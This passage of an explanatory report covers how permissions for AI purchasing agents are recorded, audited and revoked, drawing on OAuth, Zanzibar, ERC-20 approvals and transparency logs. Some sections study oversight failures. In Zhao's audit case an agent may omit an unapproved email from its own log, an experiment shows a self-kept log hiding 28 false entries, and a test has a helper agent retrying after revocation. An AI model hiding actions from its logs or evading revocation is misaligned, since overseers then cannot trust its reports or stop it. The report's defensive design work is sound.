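Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally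 decided whether Perplexity is liable.

If other courts follow the August ruling, Birch would have trouble using hacking law against the company that made Ash's agent, as long as the agent ran on Ash's computers and worked like Comet. Birch could still enforce its contract with Ash or block the agent.

### Easements for software

A third approach would let the platform keep ownership of its system but require it to allow others limited use. *Easements as an Option for API Access* (O'Reilly, 2025) proposes applying easement law to APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service. An easement is a right to use someone else's land for a limited purpose, such as crossing it. O'Reilly argues that no current method regulates APIs completely and that many lack the authority of established precedent. Easement law has centuries of precedent, and courts are used to weighing an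 owner's interests against those of a neighbour who needs to cross the land.

At Birch, an easement might let Ash send reservation requests through the API. Birch would still own the database and could refuse any other use. Ash would not have to persuade Birch to renew the arrangement every year, which would reduce the hold-up that worries Zhang and Xu.

Differences between software and land cause problems for the proposal. A footpath can stay in place for a century, but Birch may need to redesign its API next spring, and a court would have to decide whether the new version still gave Ash the same access. Each request also uses computing power that Birch pays for, and a faulty agent can send a million requests. The right would need rate limits, security conditions and a rule about who pays for upkeep, and land law offers little guidance on setting them.

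It is also unclear who would qualify. Many easements benefit a neighbouring piece of land, and an agent company has no equivalent. Courts sometimes grant a right of way to owners who could not otherwise reach their land, but Ash's buyer can still reserve stock by hand. A landowner usually cannot end an easement alone. A similar rule would protect Ash from a platform that withdrew access for commercial reasons, but would make it harder for Birch to shut out an agent that had started placing false orders.

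## What should the record of a permission contain, and how can it be audited?

Suppose Birch and Ash agree that both firms must approve the purchasing agent's permission and that either firm can end it. A year later, the people who made that agreement may have left, and a new manager or outside auditor will need a record of what the firms approved and whether the permission still applies.

### A full record

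The record for Ash's agent could have twelve fields. The right-hand column gives the check that fails if a field is missing.

| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Birch, with Ash's approval as co-owner | Nobody can check that the grantor had the right to give the permission. |
| Grantee key | The agent's public key | The service cannot tell the agent from a program using its name. |
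| Principal | Ash | Birch does not know whom to bill or whom to ask about a strange order. |
| Resource | Reservations in Birch's live stock database | The service cannot refuse a grant meant for the test database. |
| Actions | Read stock levels, create reservations | The service cannot refuse a cancellation. |
| Limit | 100 units on reserve at any one time | The service cannot refuse an order for 5,000. |
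| Start | 1 January 2026 | An auditor cannot tell whether a reservation on 30 December was early. |
| Expiry | None, lasts until revoked | An auditor cannot tell a permission with no end date from one whose end date nobody entered. |
| Right to delegate | Yes, up to 20 units per helper | The service cannot refuse a helper that the agent had no right to appoint. |
| Parent grant | None, granted directly | For a helper, the service cannot check that the agent's own permission still holds. |
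| Status | Active | The service cannot tell whether someone has ended the permission. |
| Revoker | Birch or Ash | The service cannot tell a genuine revocation from a stranger's request. |

The grantee field holds the agent's public key because any program can call itself "Ash purchasing" but only the agent should have the matching private key.

The parent field is empty in the agent's record, but in the record of the helper that reserves packing tape, it names the agent's grant. Birch's service can therefore check the helper's grant and then the agent's. If Birch has ended the agent's permission, the second check fails and the helper cannot reserve tape. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes this approach, with a reference to the parent in every token. Without that reference, the helper could keep reserving tape after the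 agent had lost access.

When a permission changes, Birch should add a new version of the record and keep the old one. Suppose Birch raises the limit from 60 units to 100 in March. If it overwrites the record, an auditor in June can't tell whether a reservation of 80 units in February exceeded the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a design in which one versioned record covers both an organisation's human delegates and its agents. The system sets aside part of the delegate's limit before it issues a single-use credential.

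### Where to keep the record

Birch could keep its records in a central store that all its services consult. Google's store, Zanzibar, handles permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and other services, and many later products copy its design. Pang, Caceres and colleagues reported in *Zanzibar* (2019) that it held more than two trillion access lists and answered millions of checks a second.

Each entry in Zanzibar links a user to an object through a relation, such as "viewer" or "editor". Birch's entry might be `stock:reservations#creator@ash-agent`, which records the resource, the action and the grantee. The entry has no place for a limit, an expiry date or the approver's name, so Birch would have to keep those elsewhere.

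The stored entries also differ from the access people actually have. Suppose Birch adds a rule that anyone who can create reservations can also cancel them. Zanzibar's Read command returns only stored entries, so a search for users who can cancel would miss the agent. Expand follows rules and groups, so it would find the agent. An auditor who uses only Read could therefore approve much wider access than Read shows.

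Zanzibar also has to handle out-of-date lists, because it keeps copies in dozens of data centres. Suppose Birch removes the agent's right to view a price file and then adds next year's prices. A server with an old list could show the agent the new prices. To prevent this, Zanzibar timestamps every change to the lists. When an application saves new content, it stores a marker with the current time, and later checks on that content must use lists at least that recent. Most checks can still use a nearby copy, because the copy only has to be as recent as the marker.

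A company can also keep a registry of its agents. The third-party guide *AgentInstance.ReadWrite.All* lists fields in Microsoft's Agent Registry for an agent's owners, creator, version, skills and managing application. It lists no field for a permission limit, an expiry date or a revoker. An auditor can use the registry to find agents without an owner, but has to look elsewhere to learn how many units an agent may reserve.

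Both kinds of store suit a single organisation. But if Birch runs the store, Ash has to trust Birch not to change the limit from 100 to 60 and claim it was always 60. A signed delegation receipt avoids this because Birch signs the full record and gives Ash a copy, which Ash can later use to prove what Birch granted.

Like any signed token, the receipt still looks valid after the permission ends. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for signed grants that work offline, relies on the surrounding system either to deliver revocations to everyone who checks the grants or to keep the grants short-lived.

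Receipts can also record what an agent did with a permission. In *CATP* (2026), the system saves the decision and the exact action before allowing the action, and blocks the action if it can't save them. The receipt refers to the policy in force at that moment, so later policy changes don't alter what the receipt proves. The receipt doesn't prove anything about later entries or about logs the operator hasn't disclosed.

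The signer matters because an agent that signs its own receipts can leave out unfavorable ones. In the design from Kaul and colleagues, the agent and the enforcement service both sign, and the receipt names the delegation that allowed the action. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts signed by the service that receives the request. For Ash's agent, that service would be Birch's, so Ash would have Birch's signature on every reservation if the two firms later disagreed about the bill.

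### Permissions that anyone can look up

The remaining option is a public ledger, a database that many computers copy and anyone can read. Ethereum, a ledger used mainly for digital money, has publicly recorded standing permissions for more than a decade.

Many currencies on Ethereum follow the ERC-20 standard, proposed by Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015). A program called a token contract runs each currency. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains that the contract keeps one table of how much each account owns and another of how much each owner lets other accounts spend. The second table is an access matrix like Lampson's, with amounts in the cells.

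Suppose Ash wants its agent to pay suppliers:

1. Ash calls `approve(agent, 1000)`. The contract writes 1,000 in the cell for Ash and the agent.
2. The agent calls `transferFrom(Ash, supplier, 300)`. The contract checks the allowance and Ash's balance, moves the money and lowers the allowance to 700.
3. Ash calls `approve(agent, 0)`. The allowance is now zero, so the agent's next payment fails.

Lowering an allowance without first setting it to zero is risky. *ERC-20*, a guide by the software company Hgraph, gives the example of an owner who cuts an allowance from 100 to 50. A spender who notices the change before the ledger processes it can take the original 100 and then the new 50. The usual remedy is to set the allowance to zero and then to 50. The spender might still take the original 100, but the owner can see that before granting any more.

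Anyone can look up the owner, the spender, the currency, the amount and the time of the approval. The basic approval has no expiry date and no list of permitted payees. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for the difference between what a user agreed to and what the contract enforces.

An approval for the exact price stops the agent from spending more than that in total, but the agent can still pay the wrong supplier, pay after the deadline or split the payment. With an unlimited approval, it can also overpay and keep spending after it has completed the order. You et al. tried each kind of violation on local copies of the deployed contracts, with 300 randomly generated instructions per test. The tests covered 12 ways of authorising a payment, and all 31,800 trials matched what the researchers had predicted from the contracts' rules.

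Newer methods fill in some of the missing fields. In an example from *Advanced Permissions*, by the wallet program MetaMask, a user lets an app spend 10 USDC, a digital dollar, each day. Agents that pay through Coinbase's x402 protocol usually sign a single payment with a fixed payee, amount and expiry. Anyone who holds the signature can submit that payment, but the money still goes to the named payee. You et al. found that 98.7% of 26,653 sampled USDC payments on Coinbase's Base network used a method that lets anyone with the signature submit the payment.

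*How Auto-Revoking Works Under the Hood* (Kalis, 2026) describes how the company Revoke.cash revokes old approvals for its customers, and its system is a working example of the parent, status and revoker fields. The customer gives the company a permission that lasts up to ten years and can only be used to revoke approvals. The company keeps the key for that permission offline and uses it to sign a second, narrower permission for its servers. The servers' permission depends on the company's, which depends on the customer's. Before each revocation, the software checks the ledger to see whether the customer has withdrawn their permission. If the ledger and the company's database disagree, the software uses the status on the ledger.

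### How many approvals people leave open

Wang and colleagues examined all 25.4 million approvals on Ethereum up to 31 July 2021. About 60% were unlimited, which they defined as an allowance equal to the largest number the contract accepts or the currency's whole supply. Only 1.8% set an allowance to zero. That figure understates how many permissions ended, because a limited allowance also ends when the spender uses it up.

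Wang and colleagues then looked at users of three popular dollar currencies. About 97% had at least one allowance still open, and about 22% also held some of the currency, so a spender could have taken it. They call this second group high-risk, which means only that these users would lose money if the approved service was dishonest or had a flaw.

Most users were probably following the default. All 22 apps in the study asked for unlimited approval, and only 5 of the 31 apps and wallets let users change the amount. Two apps displayed the amount the user wanted to spend but prepared an unlimited approval. Better defaults may help. *Designing Wallet-Based User Intervention for Approval Phishing Mitigation* (Guan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 364 people that they were more likely to set a spending cap when the wallet suggested one.

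The Wang figures are five years old. *WalletProbe* (2025) counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025. It doesn't give the total number of approvals for that period, so it can't show whether the unlimited share has fallen since 2021. It also found 20 wallet extensions that warned users about one command for unlimited access but not about another with the same effect.

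Revoke.cash's *Approval Hacks & Exploits* lists thefts that used approvals. The entries add up to about $80 million for 2024, $7 million for 2025 and $25 million for 2026 up to mid-November. One very large theft accounts for most of the 2024 total, so the yearly totals are weak evidence of a trend. Revoke.cash sells protection against such thefts, and some of the figures include money that attackers took from a service's own funds.

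One of the 2026 cases involved BarnBridge, a lending and savings service that shut down in 2023. Its programs and its users' approvals stayed on the ledger. In July 2026 an attacker cheaply bought enough votes to take control of the abandoned project, changed its programs and took about $777,000 from former users' wallets. The approvals were public the whole time, so the former users could have looked them up and cancelled them, but they had no particular reason to check.

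### How a transparency log works

Birch and Ash may not want their dealings on a public ledger. They could instead use a transparency log, where one party keeps the history and others can check that it has not been rewritten.

The log depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing one character in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes.

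Suppose Birch's log has four records. Birch builds a tree of hashes, with H standing for the hash function:

1. It hashes each record, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so a = H(h₁, h₂) and b = H(h₃, h₄).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root, H(a, b).
4. It signs the root, together with the number of records and the time, and publishes it.

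A change to any record changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, and finally the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. Suppose the agent's permission is the third of four records. Birch sends Ash the hashes h₄ and a. Ash hashes its own copy of the permission to get h₃, computes b from h₃ and h₄, and then computes the root from a and b. If the result matches the root that Birch signed, the record is in the log. Ash does not need to see the other three records.

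The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree above the records, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. For a log with 2²⁰ records (about a million), the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A consistency proof shows that Birch has only added to the log. Suppose the log grows from four records to six. The new root is H(old root, c), where c = H(h₅, h₆). Ash has kept the old root, so when Birch sends c, Ash can compute the new root and compare it with the one Birch has signed. If Birch had changed the second record, the four-record part of the tree would have a different root and the comparison would fail. Other sizes need more hashes, which Ash uses to rebuild both the old root and the new one. The proof for a log of a million records takes only about 20 hashes.

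Birch could still cheat by keeping two logs and showing one to Ash and the other to the auditor. Each log would pass every test on its own. To detect this, independent monitors collect the signed roots and compare them. If two monitors have different roots for the same number of records, Birch's signatures prove that it kept two versions. Monitors that can read the records also download each new record and check for grants that should not be there. Ash could run a monitor for permissions over its own stock and learn of any new permission within minutes.

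An inclusion proof shows that a grant is in the log, not that the permission is still in force. If Birch enters a revocation an hour after the grant, the agent can still present a valid proof, so whoever checks it must also look for later entries about the same permission.

The log also can't show that every grant is in it, or that an entry is true. If a Birch administrator gives a friend's agent access and never logs it, every proof still works. If Birch records a limit of 100 units but sets the service to allow 1,000, the log will preserve the wrong number. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues made 28 omissions and false entries in a hash-linked log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash links exposed none of them, while a separate log outside the software exposed all 28.

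Birch can make omissions harder by having its reservation service refuse any permission that comes without an inclusion proof, so that an unlogged permission would be useless there. Some web browsers similarly reject website certificates unless a log has signed a promise to include them. Birch's check would not stop someone who used the database password to bypass the service.

### Comparing three lists

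An audit can find such gaps by comparing the permissions in the record, those in effect at the resource, and those that agents have used. Each kind of mismatch suggests a different fault.

| Recorded | Works | Used | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent no longer needs the permission, or needs it only rarely. |
| Yes | No | No | Nobody set up the access, or someone removed it without updating the record. |
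| No | Yes | No | There is hidden access, such as a forgotten password or a revocation that never reached the service. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone is using hidden access. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent got in another way, or its access ended after it was used. |
| No | No | Yes | Someone bypassed the service, or the access ended on both lists after use. |

A permission that appears on all three lists can still be faulty. For example, the agent's recorded limit might be 100 units while the service enforces no limit and the agent has never reserved more than 60. An auditor who compares only names will miss this, so the auditor also has to compare limits, actions and dates.

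The list of permissions that work is the hardest to make. Birch can't copy it from the record, because the audit is meant to test the record. Birch has to read the settings at the service, follow every group and rule, and include passwords and tokens that are still valid. It should then send harmless test requests. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which the system had stored a revocation, but four of its eight gateways never received it. Those four let through 112 of the 225 test calls. An auditor who read only the stored revocation would have concluded that the access was gone.

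The list of used permissions should come from a log that the agent does not write. Zhao shows why with an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email from its agent. To make this claim checkable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March, and requires each to have a prior approval that names the recipient and the file. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a separate log.

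For one email, all three logs agree. For another, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no approval for it. This email alone disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the server has lost its log for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether the email was approved. The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log, which passes every test, shows three. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account.

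One unapproved email disproves the claim that an agent sent only approved emails, but confirming the claim takes evidence about every email. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent only approved emails. In the second, it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only the log can't confirm the claim in either. Signatures and hash links don't help, because they protect only what the agent wrote down.

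The proof assumes that the independent logs are accurate and that the agent never records an action it didn't take. Birch and Ash can't safely make either assumption. Birch writes both the permission record and the service's log, and it could alter both to hide a reservation it had cancelled without permission. Ash's log is the main check on Birch, just as Birch's log is the main check on the agent. If Birch's log shows 140 units on reserve and Ash's shows 40, the firms know that one log is wrong, and signed receipts would help them find out which.

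### How much access nobody uses

Few measurements exist of unused or ownerless access among agents, and most of the available figures measure other things. JumpCloud, which sells identity management software, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US. Its co-founder writes in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* that software identities outnumber employees in 83% of organisations, and only 21% have controls to govern them. These figures rely on managers' answers, and JumpCloud benefits if the problem looks large. The survey did not count how many of those identities had no owner or went unused.

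Test data that Zhao reports allows a rough estimate. CatchBench, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built, has 1,187 agent configurations, some of which grant more access than the task needs. One of its baselines simply flags every configuration. Its score, called F1, combines the share of real problems it finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Because this rule finds every problem, the score depends only on p, the share of configurations with too much access:

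F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the score is 0.574, so p is about 40%. The labels for that group come from subtracting what the agent used from what its configuration declared, so about two in five configurations included something the agent did not use. For three other groups, an AI model judged whether the access was excessive. Their scores imply that p is about 8% for n8n workflows, 24% for agents built with CrewAI and 49% for MCP configurations.

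These are test cases, not a sample of companies' live systems. An agent may also need a permission later that it does not need today. If Ash's agent has a separate permission for an annual stocktake, that permission will look unused for eleven months. Revoke.cash's automatic service uses a cruder test. By default it revokes approvals more than 180 days old, so it could revoke one that a customer uses every day. Birch would do better to ask a permission's owner before removing it, which is one reason to record an owner.

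### The cost of publishing permissions

Public permissions are easy to audit, but attackers can read them too. In January 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SwapNet, a service for trading digital currencies, to take money that users had permitted SwapNet to spend. According to Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem*, the attacker probably waited until a large enough balance became vulnerable. The theft began 12 blocks (about 24 seconds at the network's usual pace) after a user's transaction exposed such a balance. Eighteen users lost a total of $13.43 million, about $13.34 million of it from one user.

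The flaw made the theft possible, but the public record let the attacker pick the best moment. Few users could have reacted in 24 seconds. SwapNet took 45 minutes to pause its programs on the first network, and 17 more users lost money before it had paused all of them.

Defenders can use the same information. According to Revoke.cash's list, friendly hackers moved more than 200,000 digital collectibles to safety when a flaw appeared in a trading system that the marketplace Magic Eden had once used. Anyone can enter an account's address into Revoke.cash and see its approvals without proving that the account is theirs, which is as convenient for a thief or a competitor as it is for an auditor.

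If Birch published its full records, Ash's competitors could see which supplier Ash uses and estimate how much it sells. Thieves could look for the agent with the highest limit and the most trusting grantor. Salesloft's attackers had to break in to learn which customers' accounts Drift could reach, but a public list of Birch's permissions would give attackers similar information without a break-in.

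Birch could instead publish only the hashes in its transparency log and send the full records to the parties concerned. It would have to add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise a competitor could guess the contents, hash each guess and look for a match. Outside monitors could still check that Birch had not rewritten the log, but they couldn't read the records to spot an improper permission, so Birch and Ash would each have to check the records that affected them. The number and timing of the entries would still be public, so a competitor might notice a burst of new permissions before the holidays.

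A second log creates its own privacy risks, even if Birch never publishes it. Zhao recommends recording only the fields an auditor needs and limiting who can read the log and how long the company keeps it. Birch might record the agent, item, quantity and time of each reservation, but not the text of Ash's customer orders.

A customer waiting for the last 100 units needs even less information. Birch could publish the total number of units that standing permissions allow agents to reserve, without naming the agents or their principals. The customer would have to trust that total unless an auditor with access to the full records confirmed it.

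## How is a permission revoked, and how long does that take?

Suppose Ash's agent starts reserving stock that Ash never ordered, and Birch decides to revoke the agent's permission. Birch must decide what happens to everyone whose access is connected with the agent's. Birch must also get its decisions to every component that still accepts the agent's credential, which can take anywhere from no time to more than an hour.

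### What a revocation can cover

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by three choices. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, describes and criticises these choices. In the table's example, the agent has passed part of its permission to a helper that reserves packing tape, and Cedar, the third owner, has also given the agent access.

| Choice | Narrow version | Wide version |
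|---|---|---|
| Does the revocation reach those to whom the agent passed the right? | Local: the agent loses access and the helper keeps it. | Global: the helper loses access too. |
| Does it override other grants to the agent? | Weak: Cedar's grant still works. | Strong: Cedar's grant stops working, provided Cedar got its right to grant access from Birch. |
| Does it block a new grant? | Delete: Birch removes its grant, and anyone with the right to do so can make a new one. | Negative: Birch adds a ban that overrides new grants until someone lifts it. |

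The three choices give eight kinds of revocation, and the best one depends on why the permission is being revoked. In Cramer and Casini's example, an employee's earlier grants to colleagues should remain if the employee moves to another job, but should be removed if the employee has abused their access. If Ash is only replacing its agent with newer software, Birch can use a weak, local deletion and the helper can keep working. If an attacker controls the agent, Birch needs a strong, global ban. Otherwise the attacker could keep using Cedar's grant or the helper, or persuade a busy manager to approve the agent again.

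A local revocation removes the agent's permission but leaves the helper with the permission that was based on it. The 2001 framework then gives the helper a replacement grant from the owner who revoked the agent's access. Birch would therefore be granting access directly to a program it may not know about.

Cramer and Casini also found that some results depended on accidents of timing. Suppose Birch has given separate permissions to Ash's agent and Cedar's agent, and Ash's agent is about to pass its right to Cedar's agent. If Birch carries out a strong, global deletion just before that happens, Cedar's agent keeps its access, but if the deletion comes just after, Cedar's agent loses everything, including the permission Birch gave it directly.

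Strong deletion is also hard to undo. If the person who ordered it turns out to be untrustworthy, someone must make the deleted grants again. Cramer and Casini therefore implement strong revocation by adding bans, so that lifting a ban restores the grants it blocked.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly keeps revocation separate from deletion. An agent is registered, active, suspended or retired, and its record remains in every state, so auditors can still see what it was allowed to do. According to the paper, agents are harder to remove than departing employees because there are more reasons to remove them, such as a finished task, a change of prompt or model, corrupted memory, a leaked credential or an unusual pattern of calls.

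### Cutting access at the resource

The most direct method is to delete the agent's entry from the reservation service's access list, which takes effect immediately unless the service relies on stored results. But the agent may have access that does not depend on that entry, such as a database password or an entry on a second list for supplier prices. For example, Drift's email tokens stayed valid for about a week after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked its Salesforce tokens.

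Birch could instead use Redell's method and switch off a relay in front of the service. That works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. If the relay breaks, everyone who depends on it loses access.

Some recent designs for agents keep the service's credential inside the relay. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which makes requests on an agent's behalf during a session and never gives the agent a reusable credential. Birch could end the agent's access just by making the relay refuse the agent's requests. But a relay that stores credentials for many services is an attractive target, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed.

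### Withdrawing a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a standard way for an application to end a token early. The application sends the token it no longer needs to an address at the authorisation server, which then invalidates it. This suits an agent that has finished a job. Birch can't rely on a faulty or hijacked agent to send the request, so it would have to revoke the token at its own server.

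The IETF standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. When an application revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should cancel those that came from the same approval. Lodderstedt notes that some servers may learn that a token has been revoked later than others.

Access tokens are harder to revoke because some services can check them without contacting the authorisation server. A reference token is a random string that a service must look up at that server, so Birch can revoke it by deleting its entry there. A self-contained token carries its scope and expiry time under the issuer's signature, so the reservation service can check it alone. The signature remains valid after Birch withdraws the permission because Birch can't "un-sign" a token, as API Evangelist (2026) puts it in a blog post. To reject the token,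 the service needs newer information than the token contains.

Revoking tokens one at a time is also slow in an emergency. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request to an authorisation server to revoke all of one user's tokens. A security tool or the company's login system could send it. The server must revoke every refresh token and make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because some servers can't.

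A success reply means only that the server has started the revocation. The server may send another message when it has finished. Anyone who can send revocation requests can log people out of all their devices, so Parecki recommends giving the sender a credential that works only for these requests.

The proposal would help only partly with agents. Each request identifies one user, so a company could not cut off an application such as Drift for all its employees with a single request. If Ash's buyer had approved the purchasing agent, the request would revoke the agent's refresh token and also end the buyer's own sessions, and the agent would have to wait for the buyer to sign in again.

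The proposal is not a standard and has no formal standing at the IETF. Parecki published the latest version in February 2026. It expired on 28 August, and no working group had adopted it.

### Getting newer information to the service

The reservation service could check the agent's token with the authorisation server on every request, which OAuth calls introspection. A revocation then takes effect on the agent's next request, but the server's load grows with the number of requests. If 10,000 agents each make six requests a minute, the server has to handle 1,000 checks a second. Birch can reduce the load by letting the service reuse each result for a minute, but a revoked agent may then keep access for up to a minute.

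Another method is to publish the status of every token in one file. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) specifies a format for this. Each token contains its position in a list, and the entry at that position shows whether the token is still valid. The simplest list uses one bit per token, so a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression.

The service downloads the whole list, so the issuer does not learn which token the service is checking. A revoked token can keep working until the service fetches a new list, which can take about five minutes if it fetches one every five minutes. The specification was queued for publication as an internet standard in November 2026.

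Birch could also notify the service when a permission is revoked. The Shared Signals Framework is a set of rules for sending signed security messages between companies' systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages such as "session revoked". The service can accept these messages as they arrive or collect them at intervals. It doesn't have to ask about each token, and it can learn of a revocation within seconds.

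*Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses such messages to remove the agent's ability to prove who it is. Secure hardware holds a separate private key for each service the agent uses. When the company's login system reports a revocation, software running alongside the agent destroys the corresponding keys. A machine that is offline will not get the message, so each service also checks for itself whether the credential has been revoked.

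A pushed revocation message can reach the right company without reaching the gateways that let requests through. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues in which four of eight gateways kept accepting a revoked permission, the receiver responsible for those four had acknowledged and saved the message, but the connection from the receiver to its gateways had failed. The sender could not detect this from the acknowledgement, so proving that a revocation has taken effect everywhere requires evidence from the gateways themselves.

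### Waiting for the token to expire

A token can expire without any message to the service, because the token contains its end time and the service can check it against a clock. Suppose each token lasts L minutes, the agent renews it just as it runs out, and the issuer refuses to renew it after a revocation. If Birch revokes the permission at a random moment, the time left on the token is equally likely to be anything from zero to L minutes. The token therefore stays usable after that for L/2 minutes on average and L minutes at most.

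A shorter life means more renewals. With N agents, the issuer handles N/L renewals a minute. The table shows the result for 10,000 agents.

| Token life | Average time usable after revocation | Longest time | Renewals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.8 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 167 |

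Cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 shortens unwanted access by an average of 27.5 minutes and adds about 30 renewals a second, which a modern server can easily handle. Cutting it from 5 minutes to 1 shortens unwanted access by only another 2 minutes on average and adds about 133 renewals a second.

The averages are somewhat optimistic. Software often renews a token early so that a slow reply does not interrupt its work. If each agent renews a five-minute token after four minutes, the time left ranges from one to five minutes and averages three, and the issuer handles 42 renewals a second. An attacker who expects to lose access can renew every few seconds and nearly always has almost the full five minutes left. When Birch revokes access because of an attack, it should plan for a delay of L rather than L/2.

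The damage also depends on how fast the agent works. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on revoking delegations between agents, suggests budgeting for v(L + d) unwanted actions, where v is the number of actions per minute, L is the token's lifetime in minutes, and d is the delay in minutes before news of the revocation arrives. An agent that makes two reservations a minute, with a five-minute token and a one-minute delay, could make 12 more reservations after the revocation. Birch's limit of 100 units on reserve would still apply to these, as long as the service keeps the count. There is no similar limit on reading, and Birch can't take back stock data that the agent has already copied.

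Short-lived tokens help only if Birch also revokes the refresh token. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) describes a design in which services check signed permissions without contacting the issuer. It separates three things an owner may need to withdraw: the issuer's signing key, a single permission, and one link in a chain of delegations. Retiring the key stops anyone from creating new permissions with it. Cancelling a permission or a link requires either a revocation notice at every service or an expiry time short enough to make the notice unnecessary. The design currently relies on short expiry times and leaves immediate revocation to future work.

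### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Expiry works less well when an agent has many helpers. Suppose Ash's agent starts 50 helpers, each with a one-hour token, and Ash then shuts the agent down because it is ordering the wrong things. The helpers can keep ordering for up to an hour.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes each helper's credential depend on a steady supply of signed messages, called heartbeats, from the agent that started it. With the recommended settings it works like this:

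1. The agent's software divides time into numbered periods of ten seconds. In each period, it signs a heartbeat that contains the period's number and sends it to every helper.
2. When a helper wants to reserve stock, Birch's service sends it a random number. The helper signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The service uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is at most three periods old. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the helper belongs to that agent.

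The service needs only a clock and the agent's public key, which it saved earlier. When Ash shuts the agent down, the heartbeats stop and the helpers' last ones soon become too old. Nobody has to find the helpers or get their cooperation. The longest time for which a helper can keep working is

W + Δ + ε

where W is the greatest age the service accepts (30 seconds), Δ is the time between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the difference between the two clocks. With accurate clocks the limit is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2.

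Tokens that expire after 40 seconds would give the same limit, but 10,000 of them would need 250 renewals a second. With heartbeats, the parent agent signs one message every ten seconds, regardless of how many helpers it has. It still has to send a 168-byte copy to each of the 10,000 helpers.

Deochake also tested the method with helpers running on a real model, GPT-4o-mini, with settings that gave a 20-second limit. After the parent stopped, five helpers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With one-hour tokens, five helpers made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test lasted and could have continued for most of the hour. In another test, a helper that Deochake had told to ignore authentication errors kept trying after its parent stopped, and the service refused all ten attempts.

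Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, comparing 40 seconds with the full life of a one-hour token. Against five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A service that checks each request with the issuer would detect a revocation faster than one that relies on heartbeats, as long as its connection to the issuer works. Heartbeats are most useful when that connection is slow or unreliable.

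They also have several weaknesses:

- If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, a helper can keep working for 70 seconds.
- A thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, until someone tells every service to stop trusting the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware.
- To cut off one helper, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But every helper gets the same heartbeat, so the excluded one could use a copy from another helper. In one of the delivery methods that Deochake suggests, helpers forward heartbeats to each other as a matter of course.
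- The published algorithm rejects only heartbeats that are too old. An optional shutdown message has an enormous period number, so under that algorithm a helper could present it as a heartbeat that never becomes stale. Deochake's tests also rejected heartbeats from the future, and any real system would need to do the same.

### When the issuer cannot be reached

Suppose Birch's reservation service loses its connection to the authorisation server for ten minutes on the busiest day of the year. If the service refuses requests it cannot check (failing closed), customers with valid permissions lose service. Allowing those requests instead (failing open) may let through an agent whose permission Birch has just revoked.

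The table compares the methods, assuming that the service downloads status lists every five minutes and that its clock is accurate.

| Method | Longest delay when connections work | What happens when the service is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the issuer on every request | None | The service has to refuse everyone or allow unchecked requests. |
| Status list | About 5 minutes | The service uses its old copy until it decides the copy is too old. |
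| Pushed message | However long delivery takes | The service does not learn of the revocation. |
| Self-contained 60-minute token | 60 minutes | The delay is still at most 60 minutes. |
| Heartbeat | 40 seconds | The delay is still at most 40 seconds. |

Liu and colleagues point out that no protocol can deliver new information to an unreachable gateway. The only protection is to set in advance how long the gateway may rely on old information.

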